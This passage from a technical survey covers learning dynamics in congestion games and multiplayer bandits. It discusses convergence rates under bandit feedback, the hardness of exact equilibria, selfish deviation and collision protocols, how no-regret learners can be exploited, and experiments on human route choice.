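For both rules, if the step is small enough, each round lowers the potential by at least $\|x^{t+1}-x^t\|^2/(2\eta)$. The potential is bounded below, so the number of rounds in which the strategies move by more than $\varepsilon$ is at most proportional to $1/\varepsilon^2$. Under gradient steps, little movement means that no player could gain much by deviating, so the players must come close to an equilibrium within that many rounds. Under summed costs, little movement doesn't guarantee this, because a player's accumulated past costs can keep them from switching to a better option.

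### Too many routes to list

Real players don't see the cost of every action, and there may be too many actions to try. Panageas, Skoulakis and colleagues (2023), in *Semi Bandit Dynamics in Congestion Games*, test their algorithm on a chain of 19 junctions, with two parallel roads from each junction to the next. This network has only 36 roads but 262,144 routes. If a trip costs between 0 and 1, EXP3's regret bound is at least as large as the number of rounds, and so guarantees nothing, for the first 6.5 million rounds.

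Researchers therefore look for algorithms whose running time is polynomial, meaning it grows no faster than a fixed power of the number of players $n$, the number of resources $m$ and $1/\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the largest gain from deviating they will tolerate. Running time can mean the number of rounds or the computing time per round, and one may be polynomial when the other is not.

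Because the cost of a route is the sum of the costs of its roads, a player's expected cost depends only on its probability of using each road. On the chain, the player can therefore track 36 road probabilities instead of 262,144 route probabilities. To choose an actual route, it needs a probability distribution over routes that matches these road probabilities, and Carathéodory's theorem guarantees one with at most $m+1$ routes. For example, if a player wants to take the left road with probability 0.7 in the first stage of a two-stage trip and 0.6 in the second, it can go left twice with probability 0.6, left then right with probability 0.1, and right twice with probability 0.3.

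*Learning in Congestion Games with Bandit Feedback* (Cui, Xiong and colleagues, 2022) gave independent players the first method that approaches equilibrium in a number of rounds that doesn't depend on the number of routes. Each player keeps its strategy fixed for a block of rounds and uses regression to estimate the delay on each road from the total delays of its trips. It then shifts a fixed fraction of its probability to the route with the lowest estimated delay, and mixes in some exploration to keep the regression accurate. After $T$ rounds, the largest gain from deviating, averaged over the rounds, is of order $T^{-1/6}$. Each player must still store a probability for every route.

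The same paper shows that if a coordinator sees everyone's results, computes an equilibrium of the estimated game and tells the players what to do, the number of rounds grows as $1/\varepsilon^2$, compared with $1/\varepsilon^6$ for independent learners. Halving the error therefore takes four times as many rounds with a coordinator and 64 times as many without one. Cui and colleagues compare the two cases to a navigation service that receives data from all its drivers and one whose users have gone offline.

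They also conjectured that players don't need the blocks. *Convergence to Nash Equilibrium and No-regret Guarantee in (Markov) Potential Games* (Dong, Wang and Yu, 2024) replaces the blocks with a running average of past estimates, which improves the rate to $T^{-1/5}$.

### Gradient steps on roads

Panageas and colleagues apply projected gradient descent to the road probabilities. In round $t$, each player does the following:

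1. Choose a route from a lottery that matches its current road probabilities $x_e$.
2. Observe the cost of each road on the route, and divide it by $x_e$. Estimate the cost of every other road as zero.
3. Subtract these estimates, multiplied by a step size of $t^{-3/5}$, from the probabilities.
4. Project the result onto the valid road probabilities that give every usable road at least $t^{-1/5}$ (or $1/m$, if that is smaller).

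Each player's expected cost has the same slope in that player's probabilities as the expected potential, so the separate updates add up to one noisy gradient step on the potential. The minimum probability in step 4 limits the noise, but it also makes players sometimes take bad roads, which raises their average cost per round by an amount of order $T^{-1/5}$. A step size of $t^{-3/5}$ makes the error from noise shrink at the same rate, up to a logarithmic factor.

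The average gain from deviating is therefore about $T^{-1/5}$. Reducing it to $\varepsilon$ takes on the order of $n^{6.5}m^7/\varepsilon^5$ rounds if the players know $n$ and $m$ and tune their schedules accordingly. For the two-route game with $\varepsilon=0.05$, that is 37 billion rounds, ignoring the constant factor. This bound has to cover every congestion game of that size. In the experiments on the chain, the gain fell faster, roughly as $t^{-1/2}$.

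Panageas and colleagues, like most of the field, call this best-iterate convergence. The guarantee is stronger than the name suggests, since a small average distance from equilibrium means that most rounds are close to it. But for nine rounds in ten to be within 0.05 of equilibrium, with a probability of at least 90 per cent, the paper's corollary requires an average of 0.0005, which takes $100^5$, or ten billion, times as many rounds as an average of 0.05.

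The rule also guarantees a player regret of order $T^{4/5}$ even when opponents do not follow it. Different schedules would reduce this to $T^{3/4}$ but weaken the convergence bound from $T^{-1/5}$ to $T^{-1/8}$.

*Polynomial Convergence of Bandit No-Regret Dynamics in Congestion Games* (Dadi, Panageas and colleagues, 2024) obtains the same dependence on $\varepsilon$ when each player sees only the total cost of its trip. Players use a barycentric spanner, a small set of routes whose costs determine the cost of every other route. On a two-stage trip, the cost of going right twice equals the cost of right-left plus the cost of left-right minus the cost of left-left, so three routes determine the fourth. On the chain, 19 routes determine all 262,144. Each player reserves a small, shrinking probability for the spanner routes and infers the cost of each road from the totals. The powers of $n$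 and $m$ are much higher than when players see the cost of each road, and the paper prints them inconsistently. On road networks without loops, the computation in each round also takes polynomial time.

### Pulling the players together

Michou and colleagues prove how fast the strategies used in each round, not just their average over rounds, converge to the symmetric equilibrium. In that equilibrium, all players choose among the roads with the same probabilities.

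In the two-route game that equilibrium is the saddle at 50–50, where the expected potential falls to $1.25-s^2$ if one player takes A with probability $\frac12+s$ and the other with probability $\frac12-s$. The remedy is to add a penalty for disagreement:

$$\Phi_\rho(x)=\Phi(x)+\frac{\rho}{2}\sum_i\|x_i-\bar x\|^2,$$

where $x_i$ lists player $i$'s road probabilities and $\bar x$ is the average over all players. In the example, the penalty comes to $2\rho s^2$, for a total of $1.25+(2\rho-1)s^2$. If $\rho$ is above $\frac12$, disagreement now raises the total, and the saddle becomes the bottom of a bowl. The penalty is zero when the players agree, so it doesn't move the equilibrium.

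For costs that rise linearly, $\rho$ must exceed the steepest slope. For other costs, let $\delta_e$ and $\Delta_e$ be the smallest and largest increase in road $e$'s cost when one more user arrives. The condition is then

$$\rho>\max_e\Big\{\delta_e+\frac n2(\Delta_e-\delta_e)\Big\}.$$

With ten players and a cost equal to the square of the load, the increases range from 3 to 19 and $\rho$ must exceed 83.

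Each player follows the slope of $\Phi_\rho$, which is the expected cost of a road plus $\rho(x_{i,e}-\bar x_e)$. In effect, a player pays an imaginary charge for using a road more than the average player does, and receives an imaginary discount for using it less. The player can't see the average, but can estimate it from the load $L_e$ on a road it has just used:

$$\hat x_e=\frac1n\Big[x_{i,e}+\frac{L_e-1}{x_{i,e}}\Big].$$

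A player that did not use the road leaves out the second term. In the two-route game, if a player whose probabilities are 50–50 takes A and meets the other player there, it estimates the average probability of A as $\frac12(0.5+2)=1.25$, which is impossible for a probability. If it takes A and finds it empty, or takes B, the estimate is 0.25. When the other player is also at 50–50, the first case happens a quarter of the time, so the estimates average exactly 0.5.

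The algorithm takes projected gradient steps of size proportional to $1/t$ and explores at a rate $\gamma_t$ proportional to $t^{-1/3}$. From any starting point, the expected gain from deviating in round $t$ is of order $t^{-1/3}$. The exponent balances two errors. If the exploration rate is proportional to $t^{-b}$, noise adds an error of order $t^{-(2-b)}$ to the squared distance from equilibrium in each round, and exploration adds one of order $t^{-(1+2b)}$. These errors are of the same order when $b=\frac13$.

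The algorithm can't do better with this schedule. Suppose two players choose between a road whose cost equals its load and another whose cost is its load plus 3. Both should always take the first, but exploration sends each player to the second with probability at least $\gamma_t/2$, which raises that player's cost by at least 2. The gain from deviating is therefore at least $\gamma_t$. If $\gamma_t=t^{-1/3}$, it is still at least 0.1 after 1,000 rounds and 0.01 after a million. The same exponent appears in two-player zero-sum games with bandit feedback, for which *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence for Zero-Sum Games with Bandit Feedback and Opponent Actions* (2026) reports an optimal expected rate of $t^{-1/3}$ for the last iterate and $t^{-1/2}$ for the average.

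This fast convergence leads to a worse equilibrium. In the two-route game, the coin toss has an expected total cost of 1.5, compared with 1 when the players take separate routes. Whenever the players begin to separate, the algorithm pushes them back toward the coin toss. With 1,000 players and costs of half the load, the difference is negligible, because each player's expected cost is 250.25 instead of 250.

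The table compares the guarantees. $T$ is the total number of rounds, $t$ is the current round, and $K$ is the number of actions.

| Rule | What a player sees | Target | Sense of convergence | Gain from deviating, or time needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cui and colleagues | total cost | any equilibrium | average over rounds | $T^{-1/6}$ |
| Dong, Wang and Yu | total cost | any equilibrium | average over rounds | $T^{-1/5}$ |
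| Panageas and colleagues | cost of each road used | any equilibrium | average over rounds | $T^{-1/5}$ |
| Dadi and colleagues | total cost | any equilibrium | average over rounds | $T^{-1/5}$ |
| Michou and colleagues | cost and load of each road used | the symmetric equilibrium | last iterate | $t^{-1/3}$ |
| Exponential weights, close start (Dong, Wu and colleagues) | cost of every action | a nearby strict equilibrium | last iterate | nearly exponential |
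| Exponential weights, worst case (Anagnostides and colleagues) | expected cost of every action | any equilibrium | last iterate | up to $2^{\Omega(K\log K)}$ rounds or more |

### Exact equilibria are hard to find

All the polynomial guarantees are for approximate equilibria in which players may randomise. Finding an exact pure equilibrium is PLS-complete, so a fast method is unlikely to exist. *A Smoothed FPTAS for Equilibria in Congestion Games* (2023) notes that this is true even for road networks with linear costs, and that players who take turns to improve may need exponentially many moves.

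Play can be slow to reach equilibrium because each move may shorten a player's trip only slightly. Suppose players take turns and move only if doing so shortens their trip by at least $\varepsilon$. If no trip takes longer than $C$, the potential is at most $nC$. Each move lowers it by at least $\varepsilon$, so there can be at most $nC/\varepsilon$ moves. For 100 drivers, trips of up to an hour and a threshold of one minute, that is 6,000 moves. Without a threshold, players may make exponentially many moves, each lowering the potential by a tiny amount.

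The exact problem stays hard even when players can randomise. Babichenko and Rubinstein (2020), in *Settling the complexity of Nash equilibrium in congestion games*, prove that finding any equilibrium, mixed or pure, is as hard as finding a resting point of gradient descent to exponential precision. *The Complexity of Nash Equilibrium in Network Congestion and Coordination Games* (2026) shows that even on road networks with linear costs, the problem is complete for CLS, a class of problems for which nobody knows an efficient algorithm. These results are consistent with the $1/\varepsilon^5$ bounds, which are polynomial in $1/\varepsilon$ but would still mean $10^{100}$ rounds for an error of $10^{-20}$.

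Smoothed analysis is the study of whether a hard example stays hard after small random changes to its numbers. The smoothed-FPTAS paper shows that the hard examples for exact equilibria do not stay hard. But if every cost in the staircase changed by a few hundredths, each move would still save about 1 and each debt would be about as large as before, so fictitious play would still be slow.

### Is a designed rule still independent?

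Exponential weights, regret matching and fictitious play are general-purpose rules that a player can adopt without thinking about equilibrium. Michou and colleagues' rule is meant to make a group converge, and it makes sense only if the whole group uses it.

The penalty can hurt a player whose opponent doesn't use it. Suppose each of two roads costs as much as the number of players on it, and player 2 always takes A. Player 1 should always take B, which costs 1, while A would cost 2. With $\rho=2$, the penalty pulls player 1 towards the average of the two players, so it ends up on A half the time. Its regret is then 0.5 per round for as long as they play. In general the regret per round is $1-1/\rho$, which grows as the penalty gets stronger. Michou and colleagues suggest that players track their own regret and permanently drop the penalty once the regret exceeds a threshold.

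To set $\rho$ and the step size, the players must also all know how many of them there are, their common list of strategies, and bounds on how fast costs rise. Somebody has to settle these details before play begins, so the rule is a protocol that suits a company programming a fleet of delivery vans better than it suits commuters.

The rules of Panageas and colleagues and of Dadi and colleagues come much closer to strict independence. Both have low regret, so a player has a selfish reason to use either one whatever the others do. Panageas and colleagues' rule uses steps of $t^{-3/5}$ and minimum probabilities of $t^{-1/5}$, so a player needs to know only its own possible routes. Dadi and colleagues' rule needs less feedback, but its step sizes and exploration depend on the number of players and a bound on costs. The convergence theorems also assume that everyone starts at the same time and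 shrinks their steps together. A driver who joined after 10,000 rounds would begin with a step of 1 while the others were using 0.004.

A player who cared only about regret would also have better options. Dadi and colleagues list bandit algorithms for routing whose regret grows as $\sqrt T$, without EXP3's exponential factor. After a million rounds, $\sqrt T$ is 1,000 and $T^{4/5}$ is about 63,000. They avoid the techniques behind the $\sqrt T$ bounds because these would slow the group's convergence to equilibrium, so each player accepts a weaker regret guarantee.

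## Collisions, and whether a selfish player gains by abandoning the learning rule

The convergence results so far assume that every player keeps using its learning rule, but a selfish player might gain by abandoning the rule, and the others might then do worse. Researchers have studied this question mainly in the multiplayer bandit, a model of radio devices that look for free channels without a central controller. In every round, each of $n$ players picks one of $K$ arms. Arm $k$ gives a random reward between 0 and 1 with an unknown mean $\mu_k$, and a collision rule determines what players receive when several pick the same arm. The reward from an arm depends only on how many players chose it, so each round is a congestion game in which every strategy is a single resource and players maximise reward instead of minimising cost.

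### One game under two collision rules

Suppose two players choose between arm A, worth 1, and arm B, worth 0.4.

| Outcome | Rewards if collisions pay nothing | Rewards under equal sharing |
|---|---|---|
| Both on A | 0 and 0 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| One on each arm | 1 and 0.4 | 1 and 0.4 |
| Both on B | 0 and 0 | 0.2 and 0.2 |

If players who collide get no reward, the two outcomes in which they take different arms are both equilibria, with the highest possible total reward of 1.4. Each player prefers the one that gives it A. There is also a mixed equilibrium in which each player takes A with probability 5/7 and gets an average reward of 2/7, or about 0.29, for a total of only 0.57.

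Under equal sharing, each player does better on A whatever the other does, so both choose A and the total reward is 1. Either player could raise the total to 1.4 by moving to B, but its own reward would fall from 0.5 to 0.4. Rosenthal's potential, which here adds players one at a time and sums the reward each gets on arrival, is 1.5 when both are on A and 1.4 when they split. If players who collide get no reward, the second arrival on A adds nothing, so the potential with both on A is 1 and the split has the higher potential.

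Xu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Competing for Shareable Arms in Multi-Player Multi-Armed Bandits*, work out the equilibrium under equal sharing for any number of arms. One of their examples is video makers choosing a topic, who split the audience with everyone else who picks it. At equilibrium, the load on arm $k$ is

$$\ell_k=\left\lfloor \frac{\mu_k}{z}\right\rfloor,$$

where $z$ is the largest number for which these loads add up to at least $n$. In effect, players keep joining an arm as long as each user's share is at least $z$. In the example $z=0.5$, which puts two players on A and none on B. Barring exact ties between shares, these are the only equilibrium loads.

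Xu and colleagues prove that the price of anarchy, here the best possible total reward divided by the total at the worst equilibrium, is at most $1+(\min\{K,n\}-1)/n$, which is always below 2. Games that come close to this bound look like the example, with one arm worth 1 and the others worth slightly less than $1/n$ each, so every player chooses the first arm, leaving the others empty.

### How identical players lock into collisions

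A standard rule for a single player is UCB, short for upper confidence bound. In round $t$ it computes an index for each arm,

$$\hat\mu_k+\sqrt{\frac{\ln t}{2N_k}},$$

where $\hat\mu_k$ is the average reward the player has received from the arm and $N_k$ is the number of times it has played it. It then plays the arm with the highest index. The second term favours arms that the player has rarely tried.

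In *Multi-Player Bandits Revisited*, Besson and Kaufmann (2017) gave each player its own copy of a rule of this kind, which they named Selfish. It treats a collision as an ordinary reward of zero. Collisions lower an arm's average, so players tend to spread out. In most simulations Selfish did about as well as rules that have more information, but in some runs it failed completely.

Suppose A always pays 1, and B pays 1 with probability 0.4 and otherwise nothing. In the first round the players choose at random, and half the time they choose different arms. When they do, they swap arms in the second round, because each tries the arm it has not yet played. With probability 0.36, B pays nothing both times, and both players have then received 1 from A and 0 from B, each in a single play. UCB is random only in breaking ties, so both compute the same indices, choose the same arm and collide. Each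 adds a zero to the same entry in its record, so the records remain identical. The probability of reaching this state is at least $0.5\times0.36=0.18$.

A tie between the two indices could let the players choose different arms, because they break ties at random. Boursier and Perchet (2018) prove in *SIC-MMAB* that no tie can occur when the total rewards from the two arms differ. A tie would make $\ln t$ the root of a polynomial with rational coefficients, which is impossible for whole numbers $t\ge2$. In the example, the totals stay at 1 and 0 because collisions add nothing, so the players collide in every round and never earn anything again. They end up alternating between the arms, and a player who had stayed on A would have earned about 0.5 per round. UCB's regret guarantee does not prevent this, because it assumes that each arm's rewards come from a fixed distribution.

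For arms with means $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$, Besson and Kaufmann give a lower bound on the probability of such a lock:

$$\tfrac12\,\mu_1^2(1-\mu_2)^2+\tfrac12\,\mu_2^2(1-\mu_1)^2.$$

With means of 0.9 and 0.1 this is 0.328, and 325 of 1,000 simulated runs failed. A version with a sharper index, kl-UCB, failed in only 17 of 1,000 runs with two players and three arms. Such failures are easy to miss in an average, because one failed run in a thousand looks like noise. They should become rarer with more arms, since the players' records must then agree on more arms at once.

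Trinh and Combes (2021), in *A High Performance, Low Complexity Algorithm for Multi-Player Bandits*, add a small private random number, of size about $1/t$, to each index. While locked players alternate between two arms, the gap between the two indices shrinks faster than $1/t$, so the random numbers soon determine which arm each player picks, and the players separate. In 500 runs with arms worth 0.9 and 0.1, almost 200 failed without the noise and none failed with it. They could not prove a guarantee for several players, but they prove that the noise does not hurt a lone player's performance in the long run.

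### Protocols that assume obedience

Much of the literature avoids collisions by designing a protocol for the whole group, and measures success by group regret, the difference between the best possible total reward and what the players earn together. In the "musical chairs" protocol, which Jonathan Rosenski, Ohad Shamir and Liran Szlak introduced in 2016, players first sample the arms to find the $n$ best. Each then tries these at random until it finds one that no other player is using, and keeps it. Boursier and Perchet (2022) explain in *A survey on multi-player bandits* that players can also use collisions to work out how many of them there are. If everyone picks uniformly among $K$ arms, a player collides with probability $1-(1-1/K)^{n-1}$, which is about 34 per cent for five players and ten arms.

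In Boursier and Perchet's 2018 paper, players use collisions as messages. To send a 1, a player joins the receiver's arm, and to send a 0 it stays on its own. By pooling their results this way, players reach a group regret that grows with the number of rounds at the same rate, up to a constant factor, as under a central controller. This result disproved published lower bounds, including Besson and Kaufmann's, which implied that decentralisation must multiply the regret by the number of players. The method requires that all players start at the same time and can see collisions.

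When players value the arms differently, following the learning rule can leave a player with an arm it values less. Suppose player 1 values A at 1 and B at 0.9, while player 2 values A at 0.8 and B at 0.1. The best assignment gives B to player 1 and A to player 2, for a total of 1.7, although player 1 would prefer A. *Game of Thrones* (Bistritz and Leshem, 2018) reaches this assignment with a variant of the rule that Marden, Young and Pao designed for efficient outcomes. A player that tries an arm worth $u$ accepts it with a probability roughly proportional to $\varepsilon^{u_{\max}-u}$, where $u_{\max}$ is the value of its favourite arm and $\varepsilon$ is small. The exponents add across players, so the best assignment has a factor of $\varepsilon^{0.1}$ and the other has a smaller factor of $\varepsilon^{0.7}$. Each player sees only its own rewards, and group regret grows only slightly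 faster than $\ln T$.

Gan (2026), in *Square-Root Regret for Adversarial Multiplayer Bandits without Collision Information or Shared Randomness*, studies players who all follow a prescribed algorithm. An adversary fixes all the rewards in advance, and a player who receives zero can't tell a collision from an arm with zero reward. Gan proves that the players can keep group regret from growing faster than $\sqrt T$, up to logarithmic factors, which disproves a 2020 conjecture that it must grow at least as fast as $T^{2/3}$. The proof has a version for the proof checker Lean. The players send messages through collisions. The adversary can block these messages only by setting arms' rewards to zero, and the players then lose little by waiting. But they need numbered roles, a common clock and a table agreed in advance, and one of them coordinates the rest.

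### What a deviator can gain

A selfish player can exploit most such protocols. Boursier and Perchet (2020), in *Selfish Robustness and Equilibria in Multi-Player Bandits*, point out that it could report false results to keep the others off the best arm. It could also corrupt other players' messages, because nobody can see who caused a collision. In musical chairs it could rush to claim the best arm, which is worth 1 per round in the two-arm example, compared with 0.4 for the other.

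The remedy is for the players to take turns on the arms. If two players swap arms every round, each earns 0.7 on average when collisions give zero reward. A player who stays on A finds it free only half the time and earns 0.5. The players don't need punishment to keep them in the rotation, because it gives each player the best arm that the others have left free in every round. The same holds for $n$ players who rotate through the $n$ best arms.

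The algorithm in the 2020 paper uses this principle for players who can see an arm's quality even when they collide on it. The players estimate their own number and use musical chairs to settle their places in the rotation. They explore other arms only during their turns on the $n$th-best arm, so they lose little reward. Boursier and Perchet treat a player's whole algorithm as its strategy, and prove that no player can gain more than order $\ln T$ over $T$ rounds by switching to another algorithm. The gain per round therefore tends to zero as $T$ grows, even for a player who switches knowing everything about the arms from the start.

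They also ensure that, up to terms of order $\ln T$, a deviator who reduces another player's reward must itself lose at least $\mu_{(n)}/\mu_{(1)}$ times that reduction, where $\mu_{(1)}$ and $\mu_{(n)}$ are the means of the best and $n$th-best arms. In the example this ratio is 0.4, and the bound is exact because the player who stays on A loses 0.2 per round and reduces the other's reward by 0.5, from 0.7 to 0.2.

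If players see only their own rewards, no algorithm can have both low group regret and this kind of stability for every number of players and every set of arms. Suppose a deviator always takes the best arm. The other players receive nothing there, exactly as they would if the arm were worthless and there were one fewer player. An algorithm that performs well in that case must abandon the arm, which leaves it to the deviator. In the example, the deviator earns 1 per round, whereas at least one player would earn no more than 0.7 by following the algorithm. The proof depends on the players not knowing how many of them there are.

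An algorithm also can't easily protect against both selfish players and saboteurs. If a saboteur jams an arm, the others should leave it, but a selfish player could then pose as a saboteur to get the best arm.

Boursier and Perchet also prove that when players value the arms differently, no algorithm can be stable and have low group regret relative to the best assignment, even if collisions are visible. In the example where player 1 should give up A, it would do better by behaving as if B were worthless. The paper therefore uses a more modest benchmark, random serial dictatorship, in which players choose in random order from the arms still free. There, the expected total is 1.4 instead of 1.7, but no player gains by misrepresenting its preferences.

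### Stable but wasteful equilibria

Xu and colleagues adapt the rotation to equal sharing, for players who can see the total reward of the arm they chose. The players estimate the equilibrium loads and rotate through the places on those arms. Play is at equilibrium in all but about $\ln T$ rounds, and a deviator again gains at most an amount of order $\ln T$. In the example, however, both players stay on A and get 0.5 each, although taking turns on the two arms would give them 0.7 each. The algorithm loses this difference because it only steers players to an equilibrium of each round. When colliding players get no reward, the best outcome is also an equilibrium, so one algorithm can achieve both.

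Learning can increase the waste. In *Competitive Multi-armed Bandit Games for Resource Sharing* (Li and Duan, 2025), when several players choose the same arm, one of them, picked at random, receives the reward. The expected reward is the same as under equal sharing, but the others learn nothing about the arm in that round. Players who maximise their own long-term reward then need about $n$ times as long to learn the arms as players who coordinate and pool their information. Li and Duan also prove that the price of anarchy can be infinite. The bound of Xu and colleagues stays below 2 because it applies to players who already know what the arms are worth.

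A planner who only gives advice can't fix this, because the advice depends on players' reports and players gain by misreporting. Li and Duan prove that a scheme of recommendations and side payments restores the optimum while the planner breaks even. In their model, however, each selfish player assumes that the others have the same estimates as it does, although their private observations differ.

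Random activity can also make players willing to risk collisions. Suppose two players earn nothing when they collide, but each is active only half the time, like a sensor that transmits occasionally. If they split, the player on B earns $0.5\times0.4=0.2$ per round. By moving to A it would earn $0.5\times0.5=0.25$, because the other player is inactive half the time. Both therefore choose A at equilibrium, for a total of 0.5 instead of 0.7. They would split only if each were active at least 60 per cent of the time.

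*Approximating Optimal Policies in Heterogeneous Asynchronous Multi-player Bandits* (Arroues-Paykin, Boursier and Perchet, 2026) shows that such losses have no upper limit. In one of its examples, ten players are each active half the time, and the second arm is worth only $4^{-10}$. Everybody chooses the first arm, which pays only if exactly one player is active, and this happens in about 1 per cent of rounds. If only one player used that arm, it would pay half the time. Every equilibrium of the game is of this kind, so even the best one earns about fifty times less than a single player would alone. Each player gains a little by using the first arm and ignores the much larger harm to the others.

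The paper also shows that the loss can be small. When the arms are equally good, each player is active at most 1 per cent of the time, and there is an average of about half an active player per arm, the price of anarchy is at most 1.015. If that average is about five, the bound rises to 11. These players know the arms' values and each other's activity rates, so the results describe the equilibria but don't show whether learners would reach them.

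### Grim trigger and the folk theorem

Players who meet repeatedly can use threats to sustain better outcomes. Under grim trigger, a player cooperates until somebody deviates, then punishes forever. Suppose two players under equal sharing agree to swap arms every round, for an average of 0.7 each. The player whose turn it is on B could switch to A and earn 0.5 that round instead of 0.4. If the other player then stays on A permanently, the deviator earns 0.5 in every later round instead of averaging 0.7.

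Suppose a reward in the next round is worth $\delta$ times the same reward now. Keeping to the agreement yields 0.4 followed by 1, over and over, so it is worthwhile if

$$0.4+\delta\ \ge\ 0.5+0.5\,\delta,$$

which means that $\delta$ must be at least 0.2. If both players know which round is the last, the threat has no force there, and strict reasoning unravels the agreement backwards from that round. For approximate equilibria this hardly matters. A player could gain at most 0.1 in total, by taking A in the last round if that was its turn on B.

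The general result is the folk theorem, an early version of which James Friedman published in 1971. If players are patient enough and see one another's actions, then, under mild conditions, repeated play can sustain any feasible average rewards that give each player more than the others can hold it down to. Under equal sharing, each player can secure 0.5 by always taking A, so repeated play can sustain 0.7 each, or 0.85 for one player and 0.55 for the other. The theorem does not determine which of these will occur.

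When colliding players receive no reward, rotation needs no threat of punishment to sustain it, but honest communication does. If players can see collisions, the 2020 paper by Boursier and Perchet uses grim-trigger-style punishments to deter tampering with messages. Group regret is then close to that of a central controller, and nobody gains much by cheating. In the two-arm example, the harshest punishment is to take A with probability 5/7, which limits the other player to 2/7 per round on either arm. Since the other player earns the same on both arms, it can play the same mixture without losing anything, and punishing is then in the punisher's own interest too.

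These threats require players to notice deviations. A bandit learner that receives a low reward can't easily tell a broken agreement from bad luck.

### Exploiting a no-regret opponent

Players who follow the low-regret rules in earlier sections do not punish anyone, so a selfish player can take advantage of them. Suppose collisions pay nothing and player 1 takes A in every round. A low-regret learner earns nothing on A and moves to B, where it earns 0.4, while player 1 earns nearly 1 per round. The learner's regret guarantee does not protect it, because no fixed arm would have done better and its regret still vanishes. Two identical learners who settled on different arms would each expect 0.7, since each is equally likely to end up on A, so player 1 gains about 0.3 per round by abandoning the rule.

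Under equal sharing, a player gains nothing from the same stubbornness. The learner's reward on B is always at least 0.1 lower than it would have been on A, so a learner with regret $R_T$ plays B in at most $10R_T$ rounds. It therefore plays A in nearly every round, and no opponent can earn much more than 0.5 per round. Stubbornness also does not lower anyone's long-run cost in the two-route game, because players who settle on different routes already have the lowest cost available.

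*Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (Deng, Schneider and Sivan, 2019) shows that in general games, under mild conditions, a player who knows the game can earn about its Stackelberg value per round against any no-regret learner. The Stackelberg value is the most a player could earn by announcing a fixed mixture of actions and letting the opponent respond. It is 1 in the example where collisions give no reward. Against exponential weights and EXP3, a strategic player can sometimes earn more than this value, because these rules respond to reward totals over the whole past.

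The following game illustrates this. It has a potential, so it is equivalent to a congestion game. Each cell gives the strategic player's reward followed by the learner's.

| | Learner plays X | Learner plays Y | Learner plays Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic player plays Up | 0, 1 | −40, −10 | −5, 0 |
| Strategic player plays Down | 0, −9 | −10, 10 | 5, 0 |

The strategic player would like to play Down while the learner plays Z, but a learner who expects Down prefers Y. The learner will choose Z only if the strategic player plays Up at least half the time. The strategic player's average payoff when the learner plays Z is then at most 0, so its Stackelberg value is 0.

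Suppose instead that the strategic player plays Up for 500 rounds and then Down for 500, against a learner who always takes the action with the highest total so far. The learner plays X throughout the first half, and X's total reaches 500. In the second half, X's total drops by 9 per round and falls below Z's total of 0 after 56 rounds. Y's total starts the second half at −5,000 and needs all 500 rounds to return to 0. The learner therefore plays Z in the last 444 rounds, and the strategic player earns 5 in each, for a total of 2,220.

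The learner's regret is only 4, because no fixed action would have earned it more than 0. Exponential weights would behave in much the same way over a long enough game. The learner is slow because of the same accumulated totals that delay convergence in the staircase game.

Deng, Schneider and Sivan also prove that no player can average more than the Stackelberg value in the long run against a learner with low swap regret. Such a learner would detect that it could have earned 10 by playing Y in each round that it spent on Z. A stubborn player who always takes A can still exploit this learner, because that player earns exactly the Stackelberg value. The stubborn player needs to know only which arm is best, whereas the manipulation above requires knowing the learner's rewards and predicting how it will respond to them.

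## Experiments with people and software agents

The theorems in the earlier sections assume a learning rule and describe the play that results. Experimenters who study people can't choose the rule, so they set the game and the feedback and record what people do. Researchers who run simulations can choose the rule and test it in games that are too complicated for a proof.

### Eighteen drivers on two roads

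Selten, Chmura and colleagues (2007), in *Commuters route choice behaviour*, asked groups of 18 students to choose between a main road and a side road 200 times. With $n_M$ drivers on the main road and $n_S$ on the side road, the travel times were

$$t_M=6+2n_M,\qquad t_S=12+3n_S,$$

and each driver earned 40 minus their travel time. At a pure equilibrium, 12 drivers take the main road, 6 take the side road, and every trip takes 30. A driver who moves alone then travels for 32 or 33, so the equilibrium is strict. But there are 18,564 ways to pick the six drivers for the side road, and the drivers have no means of agreeing on one.

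Six groups had bandit feedback, so each driver learned only the travel time on the road they had taken. Drivers in six other groups also learned the time on the other road. The average load on the side road was 5.98 with bandit feedback and 6.06 with feedback on both roads, almost exactly the equilibrium load of 6, but no group settled. With bandit feedback, 4.8 of the 18 drivers changed roads in a typical round, and the side-road load had a standard deviation of 1.78. By the travel-time formulas, fluctuations this large lengthen the average trip from 30 to about 31.

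Average loads near equilibrium could also result from every driver randomising. In the symmetric mixed equilibrium, each driver takes the main road with probability 0.68. The side road then carries 5.72 drivers on average, with a standard deviation of 1.98, and 7.8 drivers change roads per round. The students changed roads far less often, and the load varied less in all 12 sessions, so Selten and colleagues reject this explanation.

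The low variation is also evidence against the collective swings described in the section on step size. If all the students had reacted in the same way to the previous round's traffic, the load would have varied more than under independent randomising. They didn't swing together partly because they reacted differently. Selten and colleagues call a response direct if a driver leaves a road after a bad result and stays after a good one, and contrary if the driver does the opposite, expecting others to leave the crowded road. By their measure, 44 per cent of the students were clearly direct and 14 per cent clearly contrary. Four students never changed roads in 200 rounds.

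Seeing both travel times lowered the standard deviation from 1.78 to 1.67, a small but statistically significant drop. The number of road changes declined over time in all six groups, compared with two of the six groups under bandit feedback. Selten and colleagues suggest that drivers with bandit feedback sometimes had to try the other road to find out how long it took. That fits the theory of bandit learning, in which players must sometimes give up payoff to get information. In every session, students who changed roads more often tended to earn less.

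Selten and colleagues also simulated the experiment with a simple reinforcement rule. Each simulated driver had four strategies: main road, side road, direct response and contrary response. The driver chose each strategy with a probability proportional to its starting weight plus the payoffs it had earned. Of 12,100 combinations of starting weights, one reproduced all six statistics they compared, with a side-road load of 5.88 and 5.2 road changes per round. Because they picked the weights to match the sessions the model is meant to explain, the fit is weak evidence that people learn this way. The simulation does show that identical learners can turn into direct and contrary types through luck alone.

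### Sorting into entrants and stayers-out

The failure to settle is awkward for the learning theory in this field, under which mixed equilibria are unstable and players should end up with fixed habits. Duffy and Hopkins (2004), in *Learning, Information and Sorting in Market Entry Games*, tested that prediction in a smaller game. Each of six players either stays out of a market and receives \$8, or enters and receives

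$$8+2\,(2.1-m)$$

dollars, where $m$ is the number of entrants. Two entrants get \$8.20 each, and a third would cut that to \$6.20. At a pure equilibrium, therefore, two players always enter and four always stay out. In the symmetric mixed equilibrium, everybody enters with probability 0.22.

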